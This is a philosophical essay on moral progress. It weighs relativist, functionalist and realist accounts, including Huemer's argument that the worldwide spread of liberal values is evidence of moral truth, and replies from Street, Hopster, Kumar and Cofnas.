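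These merits don't always favour the abolitionist. American courts treated slaves as persons when they punished them for crimes and as property when owners sold them. The law would have become more consistent if judges had stopped treating slaves as persons. A caste system may be stable for centuries. When consistency and stability conflict, deciding which matters more takes a further standard. Even where all the merits favour abolition, they leave out what abolitionists cared about. Removing the contradictions from a slave code makes it more coherent without addressing their objection to slavery.

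David Wong's account is more relevant here because it gives morality a purpose. As Sodoma explains in *Functionalist Conceptions of Moral Progress and the Plurality of Ways of Life*, Wong thinks morality has to organise cooperation between people and bring order to each person's conflicting inclinations. Any change that helps a society's norms serve these functions better then counts as progress. Wong hardly discusses progress himself, but Velleman does. Velleman thinks the function of a shared way of life is to let people make sense of one another.

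Sodoma's 2019 thesis builds on Velleman and treats the closing of "hermeneutical gaps" as a model case of progress. These are gaps in a society's shared ideas that leave people unable to explain something happening to them. The concept of sexual harassment closed one such gap. A relativist can call this an improvement without saying it brought anyone closer to an independent moral truth.

Sodoma argues that progress of this kind need not make societies more alike. She quotes Kitcher's suggestion that two ethical traditions could keep improving forever without anyone being able to combine their achievements. Similarly, two languages can both gain vocabulary and lose ambiguities while remaining as different as before.

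Sodoma also has a political reason for preferring this picture. Kant thought Europe would probably one day give laws to the rest of the world, and people who believe that all progress leads to one place, and that they are nearest to it, can easily present conquest as help. Sodoma does not claim that Kant meant to justify colonialism or that his view of history would have justified it, and she calls her argument a challenge to believers in convergence, not a refutation. She is right to be cautious, because people can misuse a true theory as well as a false one. Someone could also believe that all good moralities are alike and still think Europe's was far from good.

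Her other argument is that different norms may do the same job equally well. This argument is better, but it is more convincing for some norms than for others. There are clearly many good ways to bury the dead, but it is less clear that there are many good ways to treat prisoners. It is also debatable whether the resulting theory is still relativist, since the norms are local but the job they do, and therefore the standard of progress, is the same everywhere.

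### Judging from where we stand

In *Friends with the good*, Eduardo Pérez-Navarro (2023) offers a reply that needs no such common standard. He says that to call a past change of opinion progress, we have to regard the earlier moral claims as simply false while remaining open to changing our own minds. He thinks relativism can allow both if the truth of a moral claim depends on the context from which someone assesses it.

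*The Way Things Go*, an earlier paper by Pérez-Navarro, contrasts this view with contextualism, on which the truth of a moral claim depends on the context in which someone makes it. Suppose Beth says that there is nothing wrong with eating black pudding, and Alice, whose standards forbid it, wonders whether Beth has spoken truly. A contextualist would have Alice use the standards relevant where Beth spoke, normally Beth's, and answer yes. Pérez-Navarro would have her use the standards relevant where she is assessing the claim, normally her own, and answer no. On contextualism, a claim's truth value is fixed once someone makes it, whereas on his view the claim can be true as one person assesses it and false as another does, and neither assessment is privileged.

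The first of two assessors, Anna, lives in 2026, condemns slavery and eats meat. The second, Ben, lives in 2126, in an imagined society that condemns both slavery and eating meat.

| Claim | On contextualism | As Anna assesses it in 2026 | As Ben assesses it in 2126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planter in 1750: "Owning people is permissible" | True | False | False |
| Anna in 2026: "Eating meat is permissible" | True | True | False |

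Anna can say that abolition was progress because, as she assesses it, abolition replaced a false belief with a true one. Ben can say the same about abolition and about the later change of opinion on meat. Anna can foresee that someone like Ben will call her claim false, but this doesn't make it false as she assesses it now. The reformer of 1750 also does better, since Anna and Ben both assess her claim as true. Whether she could have assessed it as true herself depends on whether the standards that counted in her context were her own or Virginia's, and Pérez-Navarro's definition allows either.

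But the same reasoning applies to moral change in any direction. Suppose that slavery returns after Anna's death and that Carla, who also lives in 2126, approves. Carla assesses the planter's claim as true, abolition as a decline and the return of slavery as progress, and her context is no less privileged than Ben's would have been. In a society whose moral opinions changed at random, each generation could say, truly by its own assessment, that it had improved on its ancestors. Pérez-Navarro may have shown that relativists can call a change progress without contradicting themselves, but on his view the truth of what they say is no evidence that moral history has a direction.

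*The Way Things Go* makes the bolder claim that relativism of this kind is the only view that leaves room for talk of progress. It presents those who believe in objective moral truth with a dilemma. If Alice thinks that her standard is the objective one, she must consider herself infallible. If she admits that it may not be, she can never be certain and has to suspend judgment, even about female genital mutilation. But admitting that she may be wrong does not require her to suspend judgment. A doctor can be confident that a child has measles, and treat the child for it, while admitting that a blood test might prove her wrong. A realist can likewise condemn slavery while admitting that she could be mistaken.

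Realists seem to have an easier time with open-mindedness. A realist who eats meat can worry that she is already making a mistake. Anna can worry that she has misapplied her standards or got her facts wrong, and she can compare her standards with other people's and revise them. But if her basic standards permit eating meat, then on Pérez-Navarro's view those standards cannot be mistaken. She can expect them to change, but she cannot expect the change to correct a mistake in them.

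### Ways of life we could not adopt

Williams thought that we should not judge some past societies at all, a view he called the relativism of distance. It depends on a distinction between real and notional confrontations, which *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance* (Fricker 2010) explains. Our way of life is in real confrontation with another if a group of us could adopt the other in our actual circumstances without losing our hold on reality or deceiving ourselves on a large scale. Otherwise the confrontation is notional. Nobody today can live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, and Williams thought that words like "good" and "wrong" are out of place when we speak of such lives.

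Williams would have us give no verdict on the samurai's values, not even that they were right for the samurai. He mocked the ambition to judge everyone who ever lived as playing "Kant at the court of King Arthur". He made an exception for justice, because we can ask whether a whole society was just without asking who was to blame. He also thought that relativism doesn't apply between living societies, because two peoples have no occasion to judge each other before they meet, and once they have met, they have to work out how to live together.

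If Williams is right, we can speak of moral progress since the Victorians, whom he was willing to judge, but over longer periods we can say only that societies have become more just or less just. That may be enough to count the end of slavery as progress, but we could not say that we are kinder or less cruel than people in the Bronze Age.

Fricker argues that the distinction does not separate the cases Williams wanted it to. A group of Western liberals could not authentically take up the moral outlook of a Yemeni village. Nor could they become Victorians, sincerely ashamed of their ankles and convinced that women should not vote. So by Williams's own test, we could not judge some of our contemporaries or most of our great-great-grandparents. Gray (2024), in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, defends Williams by reinterpreting what he meant by an "outlook", and argues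 that these problems can be overcome.

Drawing the line in a better place would still not answer Fricker's more basic question of why our being able to adopt a way of life should matter to judging it. Williams thought the point of moral appraisal is to help us decide how to live and what to do about other people, and we have no such decisions to make about the samurai. But we also judge the past to understand it and how we came from it, and Fricker seems right that this is reason enough to judge it.

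### Blame and horror

Perhaps judging the remote past seems foolish because we think we would have to blame the people in it. Williams describes a "queasy liberal" who reasons that if liberalism is correct, everyone in the past ought to have been a liberal, so nearly everyone who ever lived was bad or stupid. Since this is absurd, he loses confidence in liberalism. Fricker avoids this conclusion by separating the judgment that a practice was wrong from blame for taking part in it.

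Fricker's example is a schoolmaster a few decades ago who caned boys, sincerely and without cruelty, because nearly everyone thought it part of good discipline. What he did was bad, but in Fricker's view we should not blame him, because his place in history kept him from seeing caning as assault, as we now do. She calls this the relativism of blame. It applies only when the obstacle is historical or cultural. A schoolmaster today who fails to see what is wrong with caning is blameworthy, even if his own teachers beat him and taught him to think it normal. A schoolmaster in the earlier period who saw that caning was brutal and kept doing it was also blameworthy. So was Henry VIII, because the Tudors knew there was something wrong with killing one's wife.

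Fricker describes a response between blame and silence, which she calls moral-epistemic disappointment. It is a fitting response to a schoolmaster who complacently went on caning when the case against caning was becoming widely available but was not yet routine. How available an idea has to be is a question for historians as much as philosophers, and she doesn't expect them to agree.

Fricker's account is convincing for the schoolmaster, partly because she stipulates that he did not deceive himself. It is less convincing for slaveholders, who had much to gain from not thinking too hard about slavery. If an opinion is routine in a period because it suits those in power, it is not obvious that its being routine should excuse them. As Fricker says, the account is compatible with both realism and relativism. A realist can use it to explain how people could be mistaken but blameless, and so how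 there could be moral progress without our ancestors having been wicked.

People can also be horrified by a remote society's practices without blaming its members. Williams considers people who do not practise human sacrifice meeting others who do. If they are horrified, he says, they have not misunderstood anything, because whatever else the ritual may be, it is "a deliberate killing of a captive". He denies that we can judge past societies in this way when our confrontation with them is only notional. Fricker asks why not, and it is hard to see what he could answer, since a killing three thousand years ago was just as deliberate as one today.

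Horror is mistaken when it rests on a false belief about what people were doing. A Greek who believed that the Callatiae ate their fathers out of contempt would have been horrified by something that never happened. For an agent relativist, horror at human sacrifice is also mistaken whenever the sacrificers' own standards permitted it, because moral horror includes a feeling that the act was wrong. Appraiser relativists and Pérez-Navarro can say instead that the horrified person's judgment is true. They must also say that a priest who is horrified by a people who let their gods go hungry makes a judgment that is true by his own standards.

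### One direction or many

Suppose two societies keep slaves because they believe the gods cursed the slaves' ancestors. The first society's most basic value is the equality of persons, and the second's is the honour of its ruling caste. When both learn that there was no curse, the first frees its slaves, but the second keeps them, now openly for the sake of the caste.

Both societies have improved by Prinz's measure of accuracy. All societies could share this direction of change, but such learning removes only the moral differences that depend on factual mistakes. Both societies have also progressed by their own deeper standards, and in doing so have moved further apart. Anna would say that only the first has progressed, while a member of the ruling caste might say that only the second has. On Pérez-Navarro's theory, each claim is true as assessed by the person who makes it. Williams would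 let us call the second society unjust, however remote it was, but he would not infer that its members were coming to agree with us.

Only the functional accounts apply the same test to both societies. They could show that the second society had changed for the worse if slavery prevented its members from cooperating or making sense of one another, and if the slaves counted as members. Even then, the second society might improve by developing a morality quite unlike that of the first.

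## The argument from convergence to moral truth

Even if moral truth is the same for everyone, as realists think, people need a way to discover it, and evolution may not have given them one. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists cannot explain how creatures shaped by natural selection came to know moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone values. Michael Huemer responds to sceptics of this kind, taking the spread of liberal values as evidence of moral discovery.

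### Street's dilemma

Street first claims that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value. People nearly everywhere think they owe more to their own children than to strangers and should return a kindness. Ancestors with these values would have left more descendants than those who neglected their children or punished their helpers. Street thinks we inherited basic feelings that some responses are called for, rather than beliefs such as "one ought to help those who help you". Chimpanzees seem to share these feelings, and Street thinks our considered judgments grew out of them. If we had evolved like lions, whose males kill cubs that are not their own, we would probably have different opinions about infanticide.

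A realist has to explain how these evolutionary pressures are related to moral truth. If they are unrelated, our values could match that truth only by luck. Street considers the reply that reason lets us correct our values. She answers that when people reflect on their values, they can only test some of them against others, and if all of them are unreliable, the values they use for testing are unreliable too.

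The realist can say instead that selection favoured people who recognised moral truths, much as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a rival hypothesis is better. A mother who believes she has reason to feed her child will feed it, which helps the child survive whether or not her belief is true. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't rely on moral truth. Street concludes that we should be antirealists and hold that what is valuable depends on what we value. On this view, there is no independent truth that evolution could have led us away from. She admits that her evolutionary story is speculative.

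Some realists think they don't have to show that our moral beliefs are reliable without relying on those beliefs. Chappell (2012), in *Knowing What Matters*, points out that non-naturalists believe moral facts cause nothing, so they have the same reason to trust or distrust evolution as any other cause of our moral beliefs. He thinks we may use our moral beliefs to judge our own reliability. If kindness is good, and evolution made social animals kind, then evolution pushed us in roughly the right direction. Chappell accepts that this is circular, but says no one can give a non-circular answer to a person who doubts everything. Street compares such realists to someone who insists, without evidence, that she has won the lottery. Chappell replies that lottery tickets all have the same chance of winning, whereas he sees no reason to think pain is as likely to be good as bad.

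This may entitle a realist to keep her moral beliefs, but it gives an antirealist no reason to become a realist. Huemer tries to provide such a reason by starting from historical facts that both sides could accept.

### Huemer's argument

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, defends a modest non-naturalist realism. He thinks we know some moral truths through the same capacity for reasoning that gives us mathematics, although perhaps only a small minority of moral beliefs amount to knowledge. By liberal values he means recognition of the moral equality of persons, respect for the dignity of the individual, and opposition to gratuitous coercion and violence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

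1. Over the past few centuries, attitudes to war, torture, slavery, race, the position of women, democracy and empire have moved toward liberal values in nearly every country.
2. If liberal values are objectively correct and people have some ability to recognise this, we should expect such a movement.
3. Anyone who explains moral beliefs without moral truth has to treat this movement on so many issues at once as a large coincidence.
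4. An explanation that leads us to expect a pattern is better than one that makes it a coincidence.
5. So the best explanation is that liberal values are objectively correct and that people have been coming to recognise this.

Some of the evidence for the first premise is hard to dispute. Slavery was legal in much of the world two centuries ago and is now illegal in every country. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, but about half were by 2010. Huemer thought democracy was "poised to take over the globe", which looks less likely now. Attitudes to private violence have also changed. In 1804 Aaron Burr, then Vice President of the United States, killed the former Treasury Secretary Alexander Hamilton in a duel over disparaging remarks.

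Huemer also says the trend has lasted for millennia, but his evidence for this is thinner. To show that people used to admire war, he quotes Friedrich Nietzsche, Henry Adams and Émile Zola, who all wrote in the late nineteenth century. The quotations are good evidence that opinion has changed since then. But if educated Europeans and Americans still admired war so recently, it is doubtful that opinion had been turning against it for thousands of years.

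Huemer supports the third premise by arguing against piecemeal explanations. Abraham Lincoln freed most American slaves partly to help the Union win the Civil War, but this doesn't explain why slavery ended in every other country too. Perhaps slavery suited farms better than factories, so industrialisation ended it everywhere. Then we would need separate explanations for women's suffrage, the abolition of torture, and so on. Huemer thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if these separate causes all pushed opinion toward one coherent moral outlook. He is right about separate causes, but a single cause behind all the changes, such as rising wealth, would remove the coincidence. Huemer concedes that he cannot anticipate every explanation.

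### The figures for violence

Huemer's most striking numbers are about killing. He reports estimates that between 10% and 30% of all deaths in "primitive" societies were killings, mostly in war. The estimates come from seven societies that anthropologists studied and sixteen prehistoric ones whose remains archaeologists examined for signs of violence. He reports that the share was much lower in twentieth-century Europe and the United States, despite two world wars, and that the European murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today.

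Huemer relies on the psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) for the wider pattern, and critics have disputed Pinker's data. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson argues that the archaeological sites on Pinker's list had unusually many violent deaths and do not represent prehistory as a whole. This objection also applies to Huemer's prehistoric figures, which come from two of the compilations Pinker used.

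Other critics doubt that war has declined since 1945. A few enormous wars account for most war deaths, and long gaps between such wars can occur by chance. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the relative peace since the Second World War would have to last another century or more to be statistically distinguishable from a chance gap. Pinker has answered that he was describing a past decline, not promising that it would continue. But Clauset's calculation also gives reason to doubt that the past figures reveal any lasting change.

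The fall in murder is better established, because historians can trace it in court and coroners' records from several countries. Its size is less certain, because medieval populations are hard to estimate and many victims died of wounds that surgeons could treat today. Huemer's figures imply a twelvefold fall since 1300, whereas Buchanan and Powell put it at about fiftyfold since the mid-fifteenth century.

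Huemer's first premise is about attitudes, so even perfect figures for violence would support it only indirectly. Better policing could reduce murder without changing anyone's opinion of it, and a country can lose few men in war because it has strong allies. But without any of his figures for violence, Huemer would still have the abolition of slavery, votes for women and the end of legal torture as evidence. The dispute weakens his claim about millennia much more than his claim about the last two hundred years.

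### Could natural selection explain liberal values?

Huemer uses the speed of recent moral change to argue against the view that all moral beliefs are adaptations produced by natural selection. Anyone who holds this view must choose among three accounts of liberal values, and Huemer thinks each one fails.

If liberal values have always helped people to reproduce, they should have spread long ago, since human beings lived for some two hundred thousand years before recorded history. If liberal values have never helped, selection may explain why our ancestors admired conquest but not why so many of their descendants stopped. Huemer welcomes this possibility, because it discredits illiberal beliefs but not liberal ones. Lastly, liberal values might help people to reproduce only in modern societies. But racial segregation was still the law in parts of the United States in the early 1960s, and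 a falling birth rate among racists does not explain why it lost support.

Genes can also have different effects in different surroundings, but Huemer sees no reason to believe that they dispose people to be harsh when life is dangerous and generous when it is safe. Aristocrats were rich and secure, yet they were usually the oppressors. And if the disposition responds to the wealth of a whole society, it could not have evolved by natural selection, because until recently all societies were poor.

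The point about aristocrats is a fair objection to the simplest version of the idea. The other reply is weaker, because a trait can respond to new surroundings without having evolved for them. People in rich countries have grown taller over the past two centuries because they ate better as children, even though human growth did not evolve for modern food supplies.

The three-way challenge also has little effect on Street's position. She says that culture, history and reflection have shaped our values along with natural selection, so she does not have to explain liberalism by reproductive success. She only needs an explanation that does not rely on insight into moral truth.

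### Bias and reform

Huemer thinks such insight is the natural explanation because liberal beliefs run against our biases. Given both evolution and culture, we would expect people to favour their own group and admire successful conquest. The belief that all persons are morally equal goes against these tendencies. Huemer also gives the example of adultery. A wife's infidelity could lead a man to spend years raising a rival's child, so we would expect selection to have made men furious about it. Traditional Jewish, Christian and Islamic doctrine made adultery punishable by death, but most people in liberal societies now consider it grounds for divorce.

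A belief that opposes one bias may still come from another. Street could say that people gave up contempt for foreigners by extending sympathy and a sense of fairness to them, and that these feelings evolved too. Huemer would have to show that reasoning led people to extend these feelings, and that they were right to do so.

Huemer describes a process that could have achieved this. In a society with bad norms, a few people are slightly less biased than the rest and notice some of its errors, though rarely all of them. In the seventeenth century, for instance, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but thought that atheists should not be tolerated. Reformers like Locke persuade others, and the next generation starts from better norms and can notice a few more errors. No one has to be very wise for this to work. Huemer says that reformers tend to win because they reason better than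 their opponents and are more often writers, professors or political leaders.

The first reason is convincing only to someone who already thinks the old norms were mistaken. The second gives no support to realism, because influential people can spread false opinions as well as true ones. Many of the illiberal opinions that Huemer quotes came from influential people. Aristotle, for example, called the just acquisition of slaves "a species of hunting or war".

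Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, describes several ways in which people can come to agree without good reasons. Audiences may give in to a speaker's eloquence or good looks. Occupiers can deprive the people whose land they take of the means to keep their moral views alive. People also dislike standing out. In the 1930s the psychologist Muzafer Sherif asked people in a dark room to judge the movement of a spot of light. Their judgments differed widely at first but grew closer when they had to announce them aloud. The light only appeared to move, so they converged on an illusion. Hassan does not show that moral opinion spread in any of these ways. He concludes that a realist cannot rely on the mere fact that people changed their minds, and needs a history of why they did.

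### Agreement under ideal conditions

Other realists appeal to the agreement that people would reach if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes. This ideal convergence differs from the actual convergence that historians can record. A tyrant could produce actual agreement by killing everyone who disagreed with him, and two people who would agree if they were better informed may disagree all their lives.

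The philosopher Michael Smith relied on ideal convergence in *The Moral Problem* (1994). As he explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024), he held that a state of affairs is desirable only if every possible being whose desires were beyond rational criticism would want it. He was optimistic that such states of affairs exist. Arguments had settled disputes about slavery, workers' rights and women's rights that once seemed hopeless, and he thought the discovery of moral truths best explained this success.

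Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, objects that history is poor evidence for Smith's claim. He argues that many of the arguments that produced agreement contained factual and logical mistakes, or were aimed at people in no position to object, and that most were between people who already shared a moral vocabulary and education. Smith needs cases in which facts and good reasoning led people from radically different cultures to agree, and Sobel finds none in Smith's book.

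Sobel also sees a problem with Parfit's hope that people will agree once they have studied ethics for longer without religious constraints. If religion has been such an obstacle, most past moral agreement came from the kind of argument that Parfit distrusted, so we can't infer from it where free argument would lead.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit tried to show that much of the agreement already exists. *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (Baumann, 2018) sets out the argument. In Parfit's version of Kantianism, Kantians follow the principles everyone could rationally will. Rule consequentialists follow the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best, and contractualists follow those no one could reasonably reject. Parfit argues that these are the same principles, and says the three groups are "climbing the same mountain on different sides".

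Parfit reached this result by revising each theory into what he considered its best form, and philosophers from all three traditions have complained that he misrepresented theirs. Baumann is willing to grant that the revised theories agree about which acts are wrong, but he objects that they still disagree about why. All three might condemn slavery, but one would do so because of its bad results and another because not everyone could rationally will a principle that allows it. Philosophers of science discuss similar cases, in which rival theories fit all the same evidence but give incompatible explanations. Antirealists about science use these cases to question whether we can know which theory is true. The three moral theories' agreement may be enough for us to know whether slavery is wrong, but we would not learn from it what makes slavery wrong.

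Smith now regards his argument as a failure, because of a problem that Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised in 2010. He imagines two excellent philosophers, one a utilitarian and the other a contractualist. Each studies the other's arguments and makes her beliefs as coherent as she can, but they still disagree. If ideal reasoners only have to be informed and consistent, nothing guarantees that they will agree. If they have to start from true moral premises, we have assumed the moral truths that their agreement was meant to establish. In 1994 Smith tried to exclude people guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he could not identify them without first deciding which moral conclusions were correct. He now tries to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent.

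McGrath (2010), in *Moral Realism without Convergence*, argues that realists are committed only to trivial claims about convergence, and need not predict that informed and rational people would agree. This protects realism against the argument from moral disagreement, but it would undermine Huemer's argument, because if realism gives us no reason to expect agreement, then agreement is no evidence for realism. Huemer accepts that a complete lack of convergence over centuries would be a reason to doubt that there are objective moral facts. Smith grants that McGrath's kind of realism is possible, but thinks it is unavailable to anyone who believes, as he does, that moral truths give every rational person a reason to act.

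Chappell asks why actual disagreement should worry realists more than possible disagreement does. We can imagine a perfectly consistent being who thinks that pain is good, and it is not obvious why this view would threaten realism more if someone really held it. In *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), Chappell quotes Parfit's answer that merely possible disagreements would be "a much weaker challenge", but complains that he gives no argument for this. A reader of the post suggests that actual disagreement is the stronger challenge because it provides evidence that an imaginary being does not. If real people disagree even when they reason well, this is evidence that humans often start from the wrong values, so each of us should worry about our own.

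The suggestion is plausible, and it also limits what actual agreement could show. If all humans came to agree, we would have one less reason to distrust our starting points. But we would still share an evolutionary history, which Street would say explains the agreement.

### Agreement in science and in ethics

Huemer answers that we don't dismiss agreement in science for reasons like this, and that the history of ethics resembles the history of science. Early societies disagreed about nature as much as about morals. In one ancient Egyptian account the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, while the Iroquois said that a muskrat made the land by piling mud on a turtle's back. Scientific beliefs later became more complex, and people in different countries came to agree once they had seen the evidence. Huemer finds the same development in ethics. The agreement is more important to the comparison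 than the growth in complexity, which proves little, since astrologers also refined their theories for centuries.

Huemer also uses an analogy with science to explain how people can know slavery is wrong even when they believe it mainly because their society taught them to. He knows that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old, although he could not say how anyone calculated its age. In most earlier societies, he would have trusted the experts and been wrong. He argues that his belief still counts as knowledge because the scientists he trusts used a reliable method. In the same way, he can know slavery is wrong by trusting his society, provided his society reached this view by a reliable process.

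Bernard Williams had questioned this kind of comparison in 1985, in a passage that Hassan quotes. When scientists agree, Williams wrote, we can hope to explain their agreement by saying that their answer "represents how things are". Geologists agree about the age of the Earth because they have measured the products of radioactive decay in very old rocks and meteorites. A younger Earth would have given them different measurements, so the Earth's age helps to explain their belief. Williams allowed that people might one day agree about ethics too, but he thought that we could not explain their agreement in this way. Hassan fairly remarks that this is so far a thesis and not an argument, and that it needs support from plausible explanations of moral agreement that leave moral facts out.

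Huemer accepts that the injustice of slavery never caused anything. He thinks this injustice can still explain abolition, because explaining an event can mean showing that it was to be expected. On his account, human moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time, and slavery is unjust, so people were likely to recognise its injustice eventually. People also tend to abolish what they generally consider seriously unjust, so they were likely to abolish slavery.

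Huemer could also reply to Williams that mathematical facts cause nothing either, yet nobody infers that mathematicians agree for reasons unconnected with mathematical truth. This reply shows that agreement can be guided by facts that have no effects. But someone who doubts a theorem can check its proof step by step, whereas Smith's two philosophers could go through each other's arguments and still disagree. Huemer's explanation of abolition also starts from the claim that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, which Street and Williams doubt.

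### The premise that carries the most weight

The third premise, that Huemer's opponents must posit a coincidence, matters most. Historians may narrow the first premise, but the changes of the last two centuries are real. The second is easy to grant because it assumes more than realism. Realism alone would not lead us to expect liberal values to spread, since the moral truth might have favoured obedience or piety. Huemer adds that liberal values are correct and that people can recognise this. These additions need support from the trend, which they get only if other explanations of it do worse.

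Some invented numbers illustrate how much depends on this. Suppose that someone is initially 10% confident in Huemer's liberal realism and thinks that, if it is true, the chance of a worldwide liberal trend was 60%. Let q be the chance of such a trend if liberal realism is false. By Bayes' theorem, her confidence after learning of the trend should be

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × q)

Her confidence should rise to 87% if the trend would otherwise have been a great coincidence (q = 1%), but only to 12% if some ordinary cause made the trend about as likely as not (q = 50%).

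## Explaining the liberal trend without independent moral truths

Antirealists who accept that liberal values have spread have to show that this was fairly likely even if there were no moral truths for people to discover, which means showing that q in the calculation above was not small. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that Huemer finds a coincidence only because he treats one connected process as many separate ones.

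### One process or many

Huemer lists nine issues on which attitudes have become more liberal. If opinion on each had been equally likely to move either way, independently of the others, the chance of all nine moving in the liberal direction would have been 1 in 512. But the changes affected one another. Hopster points out that slavery was usually a racist practice, so opposition to slavery and opposition to racism grew together. Colonies that demanded independence appealed to the sovereignty of the people, which is also an argument for democracy. If such links reduced the nine issues to three independent groups, the chance would have been 1 in 8, and if they made the whole trend a single process, 1 in 2.

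Societies also influenced one another. The French revolutionaries had the American Revolution as an example, and India's independence movement inspired many others. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 at the United Nations rather than each arriving at it separately. Hopster thinks centuries of globalisation could be expected to move values in roughly the same direction.

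Hopster concedes that this explains why the changes went together but not why they went in a liberal direction. Societies that copied one another could all have become more hierarchical. So he next looks at circumstances that many societies shared. They grew richer, healthier and better educated, and people who live well have less reason to fight. Europeans also shared the experience of Nazi rule, which discredited racism and violence and helped liberal values spread in the following decades. The collapse of the Soviet Union later helped them spread further.

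Hopster describes part of this as learning lessons from history. An antirealist can say this because the lesson can be a factual one, such as that racist government leads to mass murder. People who already dread mass murder will then turn against racist government, whether or not there is an independent moral truth about it. A realist will answer that they were right to dread it, and Hopster's history doesn't show otherwise.

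Finally, Hopster argues that similar problems of cooperation encourage similar norms. Trade and migration brought people of different ethnicities into lasting contact, and industry made it easier to replace slaves with wage labourers. Norms of equal treatment may have helped strangers work together in these new conditions. So realists and antirealists should both expect some convergence. Sauer also thinks that cultural evolution can explain the moral changes we welcome, and that realism cannot.

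This step matters most, because it would explain why the trend was liberal, but Hopster gives less evidence for it than for the others. The Roman and Ottoman empires organised trade among many peoples for centuries using rank and slavery, and Hopster accepts that a problem may have more than one solution. To explain the trend, he would have to show why equality worked better than rank specifically in industrial economies.

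### Consistency reasoning

Explanations based on economic and political causes seem to leave out reformers' arguments. Suppose someone thinks we should respect the interests of people in our own tribe, then comes to see no morally relevant difference between them and outsiders. She concludes that we should respect outsiders' interests too. Huemer says that her new insight is not a truth of logic and must come from moral intuition. Hopster instead traces it to consistency reasoning, described by the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar in 2012, in which people compare their judgments about particular cases and try to treat like cases alike.

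In Kumar's example, a dog owner who eats meat finds dog fighting abhorrent. A vegetarian friend asks her how factory farming is any different. She might say that dogs are intelligent, but her friend can reply that pigs are equally intelligent. She now seems to hold three beliefs that cannot all be true:

1. Dog fighting is wrong.
2. Factory farming is not wrong.
3. There is no morally relevant difference between them.

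Kumar expects a person who condemns dog fighting but accepts factory farming to change her mind about factory farming. But she would be just as consistent if she stopped condemning dog fighting, or if she found a relevant difference between the two that she had overlooked. According to Campbell and Kumar, people revise whichever judgment seems less tenable to them. Their earlier feelings therefore determine how they resolve the inconsistency. A woman who loves dogs will probably keep her horror at dog fighting, whereas a man who has enjoyed dog fights all his life may decide that both practices are fine.

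Hopster accepts this and says that societies have often become less inclusive in the name of consistency. A government that has taken away one minority's rights may ask why it should make an exception for another. So consistency reasoning explains how a moral change on one issue can spread to others, but it doesn't explain why more people have extended their concern than withdrawn it.

It is also unclear how many minds consistency reasoning has changed. Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, believe it helped bring about gay rights. Sexual orientation is less visible than race, and gay people are born into families of every kind, so many straight people discovered that someone they already admired was gay. They could reason that if there was nothing wrong with this person, there was probably nothing wrong with other gay people. The explanation is plausible, though affection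 for a friend or a wish to fit in could have had the same effect without any reasoning.

Kumar and May also cite experiments on two versions of the trolley problem. In one, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a large man in front of it. In the other, someone can save the five by diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. People who have already condemned the push tend to judge the diversion more harshly, perhaps because they want to treat the cases alike.

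Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, find this evidence weak. In one of the experiments, considering the push first made ratings of the diversion only about half a point harsher on a seven-point scale. Psychologists have other explanations for such effects, and giving up a belief in slavery is a much larger change. Small shifts might add up over a lifetime, but Rehren and Blunden know of no study that has followed the same people long enough to find out. They conclude that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. This counts against Hopster as well as Huemer, because both rely on moral reasoning to explain part of the trend.

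### Self-interest and the egalitarian past

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, explains the liberal trend more directly. Most people dislike being bullied, exploited or attacked, and liberal norms protect the many from the powerful few. Majorities therefore tend to establish such norms, at least for themselves, when they can.

Cofnas thinks this first happened in prehistory. Our remote ancestors probably lived as chimpanzees do, under a dominant male who took what he wanted. According to the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, men who would otherwise have been subordinate eventually banded together to keep anyone from dominating the group. Boehm reports that no nomadic foragers on record allow one man to give another direct orders, and that all have strict rules for sharing the meat of large animals.

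Farming, which began about 10,000 years ago, supported populations too large to manage without leaders. Farmers' armies then destroyed or absorbed the foragers they met. A dozen hunters could deal with a bully, but peasants could not easily overthrow a king with soldiers. Majorities therefore took thousands of years to recover some of the power they had lost. If Cofnas is right, part of the liberal trend is a return to the way people lived before farming.

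This would undermine Huemer's account of gradual progress from an illiberal past. But it relies on studies of twentieth-century foragers, who may have lived quite differently from people 100,000 years ago. Cofnas also acknowledges that the return is only partial. Women in foraging societies typically had less political influence than men, and foragers often fought their neighbours without mercy. The men's refusal to take orders from one another therefore did not amount to recognising the moral equality of persons.

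So Cofnas needs to explain why liberal norms spread to people who had little power to demand them. Part of his answer is that one group's success encourages others. In 1780 an enslaved Massachusetts woman named Bett heard a public reading of the state's new constitution, which said that all men were born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. In France, Olympe de Gouges replied to the revolutionaries' declaration of the rights of man with a declaration of the rights of woman, and was later executed during the Terror. Cofnas asks why the men who led these revolutions did not apply equality to everyone if they had recognised it as a moral truth, and he concludes that they were acting in their own interest.

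Self-interest explains why Bett sued, but not why she won, since the court gained nothing by freeing her. Cofnas supposes that the abolitionist movement had made the court receptive, but that doesn't explain why people who were not slaves had joined the movement. A realist can also answer Cofnas's question about the revolutionaries. People often accept a principle first where it benefits them and resist it where it would disadvantage them, and Huemer thinks reformers gradually overcome this sort of bias.

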